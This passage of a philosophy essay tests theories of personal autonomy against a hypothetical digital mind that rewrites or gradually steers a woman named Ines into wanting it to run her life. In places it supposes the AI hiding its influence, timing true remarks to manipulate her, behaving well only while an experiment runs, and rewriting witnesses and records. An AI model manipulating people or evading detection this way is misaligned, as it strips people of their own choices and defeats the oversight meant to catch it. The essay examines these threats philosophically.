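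Oshana could also accept that an unchecked digital mind would deprive a whole population of autonomy. The requirement that most adults count as autonomous applies to the world as it is, where courts and elections limit what even a powerful state can do to many of them. It doesn't extend to every possible ruler. But everyone near the digital mind would then lack autonomy for the same reason, so Oshana's account would no longer distinguish the Ines whose values the digital mind rewrote from the Ines it left alone.

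### From a life to a single desire

To distinguish them, we have to ask about the desire, but Oshana's conditions are about the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on her view a slave could lack autonomy as a person and still be autonomous with respect to some of his desires. Her conditions don't tell us which desires those are, so we need a further principle.

A desire can be a person's own even if she acquired it while she was not in control of her life. Nobody is in control of her life as a child, so requiring control would disqualify every desire acquired in childhood. It would also disqualify every desire that anyone formed within the digital mind's reach, including those it did not influence.

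One could instead ask whether Ines is now in a position to act on the desire or give it up. This test suits Oshana's emphasis on control, but it lets whoever installed the desire make it hers simply by giving her back control afterward.

A more promising proposal is that a desire isn't someone's own if another's power over her explains why she has it. This rules out Ines's desire after the rewrites but not when the power is unused, because unused power doesn't explain why she has the desire. But parents' power over their daughter also explains much of what she later wants. To exempt ordinary parents, we would have to say which uses of power are acceptable, and that requires the principle that Dworkin never supplied.

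### The shaper leaves

The same gap appears if the shaper gives up its power. Suppose the digital mind rewrites Ines overnight and then shuts itself down for good. She wakes up with savings, loyal friends, the protection of the law and a choice of jobs. She wants a digital mind to run her affairs, and a company offers her a much weaker one on a contract she can cancel at any time. Nobody now has power over her that she couldn't resist, so she meets all three social conditions. She is also competent and thinks herself worthy of directing her life, so procedural independence is the only condition that could keep her from counting as autonomous.

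Nothing inhibits her reflection now, so to deny that she is autonomous, we have to judge how the digital mind influenced her in the past. Dworkin's list of bad influences could rule out the overnight rewrite, but it would still leave gradual steering undecided. The social conditions can't settle that case either, because they concern her position after the shaping, which is excellent.

Even so, those conditions give her a protection that the other theories don't. To meet them, the shaper really has to give up its power. If it has misjudged Ines and she gets tired of having everything decided for her, she can cancel the contract. (A very capable digital mind might leave precisely because it was sure that it hadn't misjudged her.)

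### Verdicts on the person and on the desire

The table gives verdicts on the six cases as they stand before Ines signs anything. The last column uses the principle that a desire isn't her own if another's power over her explains why she has it.

| Case | Is she autonomous as a person? | Is the desire her own? |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight rewrite | No, while the digital mind keeps its power | No |
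| Rewrite with installed approval | No, while the digital mind keeps its power | No |
| Gradual steering | No, if she couldn't escape its influence; otherwise unclear | Unclear |
| Designed upbringing | No, if it still has power over her; otherwise unclear | Unclear |
| Unused power | No, if her control must be secure against power that is never used | Yes |
| Ordinary twin | Yes | Yes |

Gradual steering is a less clear case than the rewrites because telling someone true things isn't coercion. Ines may have regulative control if she could stop talking to the digital mind and spend her evenings with friends instead, but she doesn't if it would find another way to reach her. After the designed upbringing, she might live for decades in a secure position with nobody in control of her. Her autonomy would then depend on whether her childhood left her procedurally independent.

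The verdicts in the last column match those of Dworkin's 1976 formula in every case, because the added principle depends on the same distinction between acceptable and unacceptable influence. Oshana's own contribution is in the middle column.

Signing could also change the verdict on the twin. If she can easily cancel the arrangement, she keeps her authority, like a woman who employs an accountant. If she can't, she is in the same position as the serf, although no one has engineered her desire. Dworkin thought that a slave could still be autonomous. Oshana holds that a person can autonomously choose to become a slave but stops being autonomous once she is one.

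### Perfectionism

Christman objects that theories like Oshana's don't suit the liberal politics for which he designed his own theory. He argues that if a theory excludes some ways of life, it turns autonomy into an ideal that people can accept or reject. He is accusing such theories of perfectionism, the view that the state should promote a particular ideal of how to live. He thinks Oshana is implicitly committed to an egalitarian ideal, because no other political arrangement would be consistent with autonomy as she defines it. *Toward An Expressivist View of Women’s Autonomy* quotes him as calling it "dangerous" to build egalitarian relationships into the definition of autonomy.

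One reply is that Christman's own theory isn't fully neutral, since he counts a severely restrictive education as distorting a person's reflection. Baumann cites John Santiago's argument that such conditions already require an autonomous person to have something like a good social position. If so, Christman and Oshana differ about how good that position must be. But Christman could answer that such an education matters to him only because it impairs the person's ability to reflect.

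Oshana replies by distinguishing personal from political autonomy. As Daventry (2020) explains in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, political autonomy concerns a person's standing against the state and other public institutions. Someone can have that standing without governing her own life, and a liberal society leaves her free to live in self-sacrifice and subservience if those are her values. Daventry describes political autonomy as having the authority to govern oneself and personal autonomy as actually doing so, which requires more.

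This is a good answer to Christman, but it leaves a problem about engineered citizens. Ines would presumably keep her political autonomy after the rewrite, since she reflects as well as anyone. If a digital mind rewrote most of a country's voters, they would all keep theirs too, and the laws they endorsed might count as legitimate. Oshana could say that these voters weren't governing their own lives, but that alone wouldn't justify ignoring their endorsement of the laws.

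### Resisters and disrespect

Oshana can also seem to give too little credit to people who cope well with bad circumstances. Diana Meyers points out that some people thrive on defying social norms. Baumann imagines a woman who loses her job, and with it some of the resources Oshana requires for autonomy, but who copes inventively and becomes financially independent again. He finds it counterintuitive to deny that she is autonomous in the meantime, and concludes that Oshana's account is too static, at least for someone interested in how a person leads her life over time. Oshana could reply that the woman is using her skills to regain autonomy she has partly lost. Either way, the objection is weaker when the threat is a digital mind that no human could overcome through resourcefulness.

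A more common complaint is that demanding theories are disrespectful to the people they classify as not autonomous. Christman says that if a woman has accepted a subservient position out of sincere and reflective religious devotion, denying that she is autonomous amounts to silencing her. Marilyn Friedman argues that if two theories are otherwise about equally convincing, we should prefer the less demanding one because it will lead us to respect more people.

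Daventry finds this argument hard to make precise. Disrespect can show that a theory is wrong only if calling certain people non-autonomous would be disrespectful even before we know what autonomy is. Yet we define freedom and morality without worrying that the definitions will insult people who turn out to be unfree or immoral. She adds that many philosophers base respect for persons on the capacity for autonomy, which someone can have without being able to exercise it. Taliban Woman surely has that capacity. Daventry is mainly defending theories that restrict what an autonomous person may value, but her reply suits Oshana's theory even better, because Oshana faults the woman's circumstances, not her judgment.

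Daventry notes that the people critics want to protect usually believe they guide their own lives. The rewritten Ines believes this too, but the digital mind could have given her that belief, so we can respect her without accepting it as true.

### Khader's case and the licence to interfere

Khader objects to constitutive theories because of what they would lead people to do. She thinks feminists need the concept of autonomy both as an ideal of character and as a limit on paternalism, and that theories like Oshana's serve neither purpose in an unjust society.

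She argues that treating them as an ideal would require oppressed people to harm or subordinate themselves, because behaviour that promotes equality in a fairer society can be ruinous in their own. For example, a wife who refused to look after her husband's parents might be acting as an independent woman should, but lose her home for it.

The argument about paternalism is that if autonomy protects people from being overruled, and oppression takes autonomy away, the most oppressed people have the least protection. Khader takes an example from Uma Narayan, in which women veil partly because they depend on income from a shrine that attracts visitors because of the women's visible purity. Closing the shrine to liberate them would leave them worse off. The women know this better than reformers do, and Khader thinks that reformers who discount their objections will lose information they need.

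This argument is even stronger when the power is unused. Suppose that everyone who lives near the digital mind lacks autonomy because it could reshape them. If only autonomous people have a claim against paternalism, then the digital mind's power to reshape them would remove the objection to its using that power, even though it is the paternalist they have most reason to fear.

Oshana can avoid this conclusion because she denies that a lack of personal autonomy justifies interference. Political autonomy protects people from interference, and they can keep it even while someone else dominates them. Suzy Killmister, whom Daventry cites, holds that the capacity for autonomy is enough to make someone a political equal. Mackenzie also accepts that others might use strict conditions for autonomy as an excuse to take away people's legal rights. But she thinks the same conditions help show how relationships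 and institutions can prevent people from governing themselves even when they have those rights.

Khader could respond that political autonomy is then the concept feminists need for limiting paternalism, and that Oshana's distinction protects people only if officials remember to observe it. The distinction also doesn't answer the argument about ideals of character. But it lets Oshana say that Ines lacks autonomy without implying that anyone may cancel her contract. Cancelling it against her will would be paternalism, even if a shaper gave her the wish to sign. It would not be paternalism to prevent the digital mind from reshaping people who never agreed to it, and Oshana's theory gives a reason to do so even if the digital mind has left everyone alone so far.

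## Tests that do not rest on the shaped person's approval

Oshana's social conditions are hard to fake, but they don't settle whether this particular desire is Ines's own. Other philosophers have proposed conditions that apply to the desire itself and that a shaper can't meet just by making Ines approve of it.

### Influences that have to stay hidden

One of these conditions comes from work on adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Jon Elster's story of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. For Elster, this happens unconsciously and spares the fox the discomfort of wanting what he can't have. Ben Colburn agrees that this kind of change undermines autonomy, and argues that it does so because it is concealed. On his condition, an influence undermines a person's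 autonomy if it works only while it is hidden from her. If the fox realised that he had stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't reach them, he would presumably want them again. By contrast, someone who can't afford to travel and deliberately learns to love gardening knows what she is doing, and her effort still succeeds.

An influence can be unknown without depending on secrecy. The woman who grew up on a fishing boat may never have wondered why she loves the sea, but she would still love it if someone told her why. Most of the influences on the ordinary twin are probably like this, so Colburn's condition isn't too strict for her.

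Colburn's test counts against gradual steering. The remark about paperwork influences Ines because she thinks it was made in passing, and she would discount it if she knew that the digital mind had saved it for that evening. Colburn can object to this even if everything Ines heard was true and her reasoning had no gaps.

It is less clear whether the overnight rewrite meets the condition. Ines would have tried to stop it if she had known it was coming, so secrecy helped the digital mind. But unlike the timed remarks, the rewrite doesn't work through her ignorance, and she might still have the desire after learning everything the next morning. The rewrite fails if the condition rules out any influence she would have blocked had she known of it. If the condition rules out only influences that stop working once discovered, the rewrite passes whenever the desire remains after she finds out.

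On either reading, a shaper can satisfy the condition by making Ines welcome disclosure. It has the most time to do this in the designed upbringing, where it could tell her at every stage what it was doing while raising her to think that a wise mind ought to shape people. Its influence would then not depend on secrecy. Whether an influence survives disclosure depends partly on what the person thinks of the disclosed facts, so the test still relies partly on the approval it was meant to do without.

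### Answering to other people

Andrea Westlund defines autonomy as a disposition to hold oneself answerable to "external critical perspectives" for the commitments that guide one's actions. The encyclopedia describes her example of two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. Westlund counts one of them as autonomous because she is prepared to consider and respond to other people's criticisms, even if they never convince her. The other woman is not prepared to do this, so Westlund does not count her as autonomous.

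In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund (2011) explains that a person doesn't have to win these arguments, but that being able to take part in them isn't enough. Christman had suggested that someone who isn't answerable lacks an ability to sift through her reasons. Westlund replies that a very deferential person may be good at constructing arguments but not expect herself to offer any. Westlund has also never been much drawn to the idea that self-government means rule by a "true" self, so she treats whether a desire belongs to someone's identity as a separate question.

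Suppose a friend asks Ines why she wants a digital mind to choose her job. Ines might think the question is meant for the digital mind and that she is just the messenger. Westlund calls such deference deep and thinks it undermines autonomy. Or Ines might have a polished answer to every objection and be unable to imagine that she is wrong. She wouldn't be answerable then either, because Westlund requires some humility, an openness to finding that one can't defend a commitment. Westlund says a character in James Rocha's commentary is in the grip of his values because he is too confident in his arguments for them.

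But suppose the shaper gives Ines a real readiness to answer for her commitments, so that she listens, concedes good points and could change her mind. It is hard to see how Westlund could refuse to count this, since most people also got that readiness from outside, from parents and teachers who kept asking them why. Rocha thinks it strange to call someone autonomous when an obscure external process has warped her values. Westlund answers that a person who holds herself answerable for the commitments the process helped to shape has "domesticated" it, because both the commitments and the process are open to her review.

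Installing real answerability exposes a shaper to a risk that installing approval doesn't, because Ines could lose an argument about delegation, perhaps to someone the digital mind never anticipated. A cautious shaper would therefore prefer to install the polished answers, but a more capable one might get the result it wants from the genuine disposition. It could keep critics away from Ines, since Westlund accepts that an answerable person counts as autonomous even if nobody ever challenges her. Or it could foresee the objections Ines will meet and know that she will weigh them fairly and remain unconvinced, which is quite possible when there are good arguments on both sides.

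The encyclopedia reports the objection that accounts like Westlund's may be too weak to show what is wrong when someone has absorbed oppressive norms, since such a person often has the confidence to defend them. The chapter *Answerability* concludes that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but isn't enough for autonomy. This distinction fits Ines well, because her friends can hold her to what she says about delegating and still wonder whether the idea was hers.

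### Rule by someone else

Michael Garnett makes that question central in *Taking the self out of self-rule* (2011). He compares "self-rule" with "self-adhesive". An envelope is self-adhesive if one part sticks to another, and it needs no inner self to do the sticking. Similarly, the word "self-rule" gives us no reason to think that a person governs herself only when some deep or authentic part of her is in charge. Garnett suggests reading the word negatively, so that a self-ruled person is one who isn't ruled by others, just as a self-reliant person is one who doesn't rely on them. If an enemy brainwashed a majority of a country's parliament, the parliament could still pass its laws without obstruction, but we wouldn't naturally call the country fully self-ruled. Ines is in much the same condition after a rewrite.

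Garnett's companion paper, *The Autonomous Life*, sets out what it is to be subject to another's will. One person can get another to do something by changing her options, as a robber does, or by changing her preferences. Someone who deliberately changes her preferences subjects her to his will unless she would endorse his intention if she knew about it and his methods. A hypnotist hired to help a client stop smoking doesn't subject him to her will, but she would if she also secretly gave him a desire to buy her book.

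Garnett adds that the endorsement doesn't count if it is itself a product of earlier subjection. The definition of subjection therefore refers to itself, but Garnett argues that it is recursive rather than circular. A person has performed only a finite number of actions, so tracing endorsements back must eventually lead to either an act that nobody else deliberately influenced or an influence that the person did not endorse. In the rewrite with installed approval, the approval doesn't count because it came from the digital mind. Without it Ines would have refused, so on Garnett's view the digital mind rules her even though she knows everything and is content.

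To help detect this kind of rule, we can ask whether Ines would want the opposite if the shaper had wanted it. Garnett doesn't put his account this way, but he holds that the more probable one person makes another's action, the more he controls her. Using invented numbers, we can compare the chance that a woman comes to want delegation when whoever influences her favours it with the chance when they oppose it.

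| Influence | Chance if the influencer favours delegation | Chance if the influencer opposes it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight rewrite | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradual steering | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Designed upbringing | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Strict parents | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| A friend's advice | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Power that the digital mind would never use | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

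Gradual steering stands out on this test, though it didn't when we looked for lies or bypassing. The digital mind would have chosen different truths to tell Ines if it had wanted her to guard her independence, whereas the twin's tired evenings and her sister's example did not depend on anyone's wishes.

The question is only a guide, because it can give the wrong answer in both directions. Like Yaffe's idea of tracking, it can count unused power as rule if the digital mind held back only because Ines already wanted what it wanted. Garnett's definition avoids this mistake because it requires that another's desire actually bring about what she does. A digital mind that did shape Ines could also arrange the opposite error by recruiting a second one to steer her towards delegation if the first changed its plans. Ines would then want delegation whatever the first one wanted, so the difference would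 be zero even though the first one did all the steering.

A shaper seeking results across a whole population could also keep its effect on each person small. If it raised each person's chance of wanting to delegate from 0.40 to 0.50 in a population of a million, about 100,000 more people would want to, yet its influence on any one of them would be no greater than a friend's.

### Teachers and reflection

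Good teachers can fail the question too. A geometry teacher mostly doesn't. If she had wanted her class to believe that the angles of a triangle add up to 200 degrees, she could not have proved it, and the better pupils would have noticed. But a teacher who gets a boy to love chess might have got him to love football instead. Few people think she has wronged him, though he may have been too young to have a view about her plan. The geometry pupils have some protection because the evidence supports only one answer. Ines has less, since sound arguments support either choice.

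Garnett accepts that parents and teachers rule all of us to some degree. He can say this without condemning them because he thinks autonomy requires only enough resistance to other people's wills, and is only one of the things that make a life go well. He grants that someone who could create herself from nothing would be more autonomous than we are, but he thinks self-creation would be a poor thing to wish for, because she would have to give up goods such as belonging to a society.

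Garnett imagines two schools to explain why education can nevertheless make people freer. Both teach pupils the beliefs and values the school thinks right, but Enlightened College also trains them to question what they have learned, while Indoctrination High prevents them from doing so. Enlightened College's graduates are more autonomous because they later revise many of their beliefs in ways their teachers did not intend. Even the beliefs they keep are less under the teachers' control, because the teaching made it only somewhat likely that graduates would still act on those beliefs as adults.

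This protection depends on the teachers' ignorance. Garnett remarks that we don't know what our children will make of the ideas we pass on to them, but a digital mind might know this about the people it teaches. If it could foresee how Ines would revise each belief, her reflection would be one of the means by which it produced the beliefs it wanted, and teaching her to reason better would not reduce its control. This plausibly explains what is wrong with the refined steering, even though it left her a better reasoner than her twin.

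Garnett developed his view for whole persons. He writes that it isn't designed to establish whether someone entered a contract autonomously, so using it to judge Ines's desire goes beyond what he claims. The view concerns how hard a person would be to rule, so it presumably implies that no one within the digital mind's reach is autonomous, as Oshana's conditions do on the stricter reading. Garnett sets aside protection from "super-powered manipulators" as irrelevant, as far as we know, to people in our circumstances. That protection would be relevant to Ines, and the traits he recommends, such as legal status, a sense of self-worth and critical reflection, might not give her nearly enough of it.

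### Asking the person she was

In the rewrite cases, setting aside the approval that the shaper produced comes close to asking Ines, before the change, whether she would accept it. This could be the whole test, so that a deliberate change to someone's preferences respects her autonomy only if she would have accepted it beforehand, knowing what would change and how.

Both rewrites fail this test because nothing the digital mind installs later can change the earlier Ines's answer. They also failed Christman's 1991 conditions. Gradual steering fails too if she hears the whole plan at the start. We can apply the test without knowing what the digital mind would have done if it had wanted something else. But the test gives no answer for the designed upbringing, because there is no earlier Ines to consult. Scoring by initial preferences has the same problem.

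The test is also very conservative. If a man grew up despising the people across the river, and a colleague set out to change his mind by introducing him to some of them, the test would disqualify the change because he would have refused beforehand to become someone who liked them. The tired Diana would likewise have refused to let her trainer change her attitude to exercise. If the test covered changes that nobody intended, it would even disqualify some ordinary twins, who might have been appalled at twenty by what they want at forty.

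A defender could ask the earlier self about the method rather than the outcome. Many prejudiced people would agree to meet strangers and hear arguments because they expect to keep their opinions. Ines might also agree to listen to true remarks, and would refuse only when she learned that the digital mind was choosing them to change what she wanted. But the man might refuse just as firmly if he learned why his colleague was inviting him to dinner, so the test gives us no reason to treat him differently from Ines. Someone who approves of the dinners but objects to the steering of Ines has to say either that the man's new attitude is better than his old one, which makes the test partly substantive, or that helping him justified some loss of autonomy.

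It is also unclear how much the earlier self has to know. Ines might not be able to appreciate the relief of having no decisions to make until she had tried it for a month, but that month might change what she valued, in which case we would no longer be asking the earlier Ines.

A shaper that had to get her consent could still choose when to ask. Suppose that on one day in fifty, after some disaster with the bank, she would have said yes. A digital mind that can recognise those days will ask on one of them. If someone else picked two dates at random and required a yes on both, the chance of her agreeing would fall to one in 2,500, provided the two answers were independent. (They might not be, since people like to stay consistent with what they have already said.)

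### Questions instead of conclusions

A designer who wants people to grow, but doesn't want to decide what they will become, needs a way of influencing them that leaves the result open. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that people will increasingly need AI to cope with complicated choices, and he worries that such systems will steer them by nudges, which change how a choice is presented but not the options themselves. Nudging applied to everything would amount to "autocomplete for life". He proposes instead that AI act like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student faces the main questions on a topic but doesn't try to convert him to the tutor's own view.

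His reason is that a question can change someone's mind by her own standards, whatever the question's source. For example, a person who defines knowledge as justified true belief might consider a man who looks at his watch at noon and correctly believes that it is noon, although the watch had stopped at twelve. Most people decide that he doesn't know the time, and they give up the definition. The revised view is their own whether they thought of the example themselves or read about it.

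Koralus describes the aim of such questioning as "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would keep it no matter which questions she considered from an appropriate range. In his contrasting example, a hungry man in a hurry would normally order fish and vegetables, but a banner on the delivery service advertises the day's most popular dish, and he orders that because he is afraid of missing out. The banner is accurate and removes no options, but he would not keep his choice if he considered further questions about what he wants from dinner.

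A system built this way would ask Ines how she would feel if the digital mind chose a city she disliked, or what her sister had given up by delegating. It would have no reason to wait until the evening after she did her taxes. It should also do well on the counterfactual question. A tutor's opinion influences which questions come up, but Koralus stresses that the student may answer them differently from the tutor and that both tutor and student can end up in equilibrium.

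A shaper could exploit that last concession. If Ines could reach a stable view either way, the order of the questions might determine which one she reaches, and a digital mind could choose the order to steer her toward one of them. A thorough overnight rewrite would also put her in equilibrium by morning. Koralus acknowledges that "the sophist can superficially resemble the philosopher", so he requires that the system really be trying to support the person's inquiry. His proposal therefore depends on the system's aim, which may not be evident from its questions.

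He also admits that no one can finally settle which questions belong in the appropriate range, because people could also dispute which questions belong in an inquiry into the range. In practice, he relies on communities of inquirers to develop a shared sense of it. Scientists, for example, are right to ignore the possibility that an evil demon is feeding them false observations. But if a digital mind could rewrite people overnight, a similar possibility would deserve serious attention, and Ines would have to consider whether her answers were her own. Once she considers that question, she may never reach equilibrium about anything.

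Koralus's practical demands may protect Ines more than the style of conversation does. He wants users to own and control their systems, with enough privacy to protect freedom of thought, and he wants many systems to compete. Ines could then take the same decision to a second system that the first one's owner doesn't control. This is a sensible safeguard for AI that resembles today's decision aids, but it would not restrain a digital mind that could take over the second system too.

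### What makes a desire hers and how anyone could tell

A philosopher might find the right account of what makes a preference autonomous and still be unable to tell whether Ines's preference is autonomous. Similarly, whether a painting is a Vermeer depends on who painted it, even if a forger has replaced all the documents that could show who did.

For a historical theorist, the answer depends partly on Ines's past. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen stipulates that an imagined agent, Artemis, has the right kind of history. We did the same with the six cases. Ines's bank can't stipulate her history, and even a perfect scan of her brain might fit several.

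The tests require different evidence. To apply Colburn's condition, an investigator must know which influences affected Ines and whether they needed secrecy. Westlund's test is the easiest to try, since her friends can challenge her themselves, though they can't easily tell whether the digital mind foresaw their objections. The earlier-self test requires knowing what Ines used to value. Garnett's account requires evidence of what the digital mind intended. A complete and accurate transcript of what it told her would not provide this, because it would leave out the truths the digital mind had ready in case it wanted something else.

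A shaper that controls the records can make them nearly useless as evidence. Suppose a friend thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone steered Ines, and then finds nothing suspicious in the records. Assume that the records would certainly be clean if nobody had steered her. If a human manipulator would leave records this clean three times in ten, the friend should lower her estimate to about 23 per cent. If a digital mind would do so 99 times in 100, she should lower it only to 49.7 per cent.

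Comparing Ines with other people might help, but Koralus points out that personalised influence makes this harder. When everyone receives a different nudge, people have no shared experience from which to notice or criticise it. Researchers could address this by giving some copies of a system the aim of encouraging delegation and other copies the opposite aim, assigning users to them at random, and measuring how far the two groups of users diverged. This would estimate the difference in the table for a group, though not for any one person. The experiment would work for a system that simply pursued the aim it was given, but a digital mind that recognised the experiment could behave well until it ended.

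Before speaking to the digital mind, Ines could also write down what she valued and which changes she would refuse, and leave the paper with a friend. This record would be good evidence against most human manipulators. But a mind that could rewrite Ines overnight could presumably also rewrite the friend and replace the paper. The friend would then sincerely remember Ines looking forward to the change.
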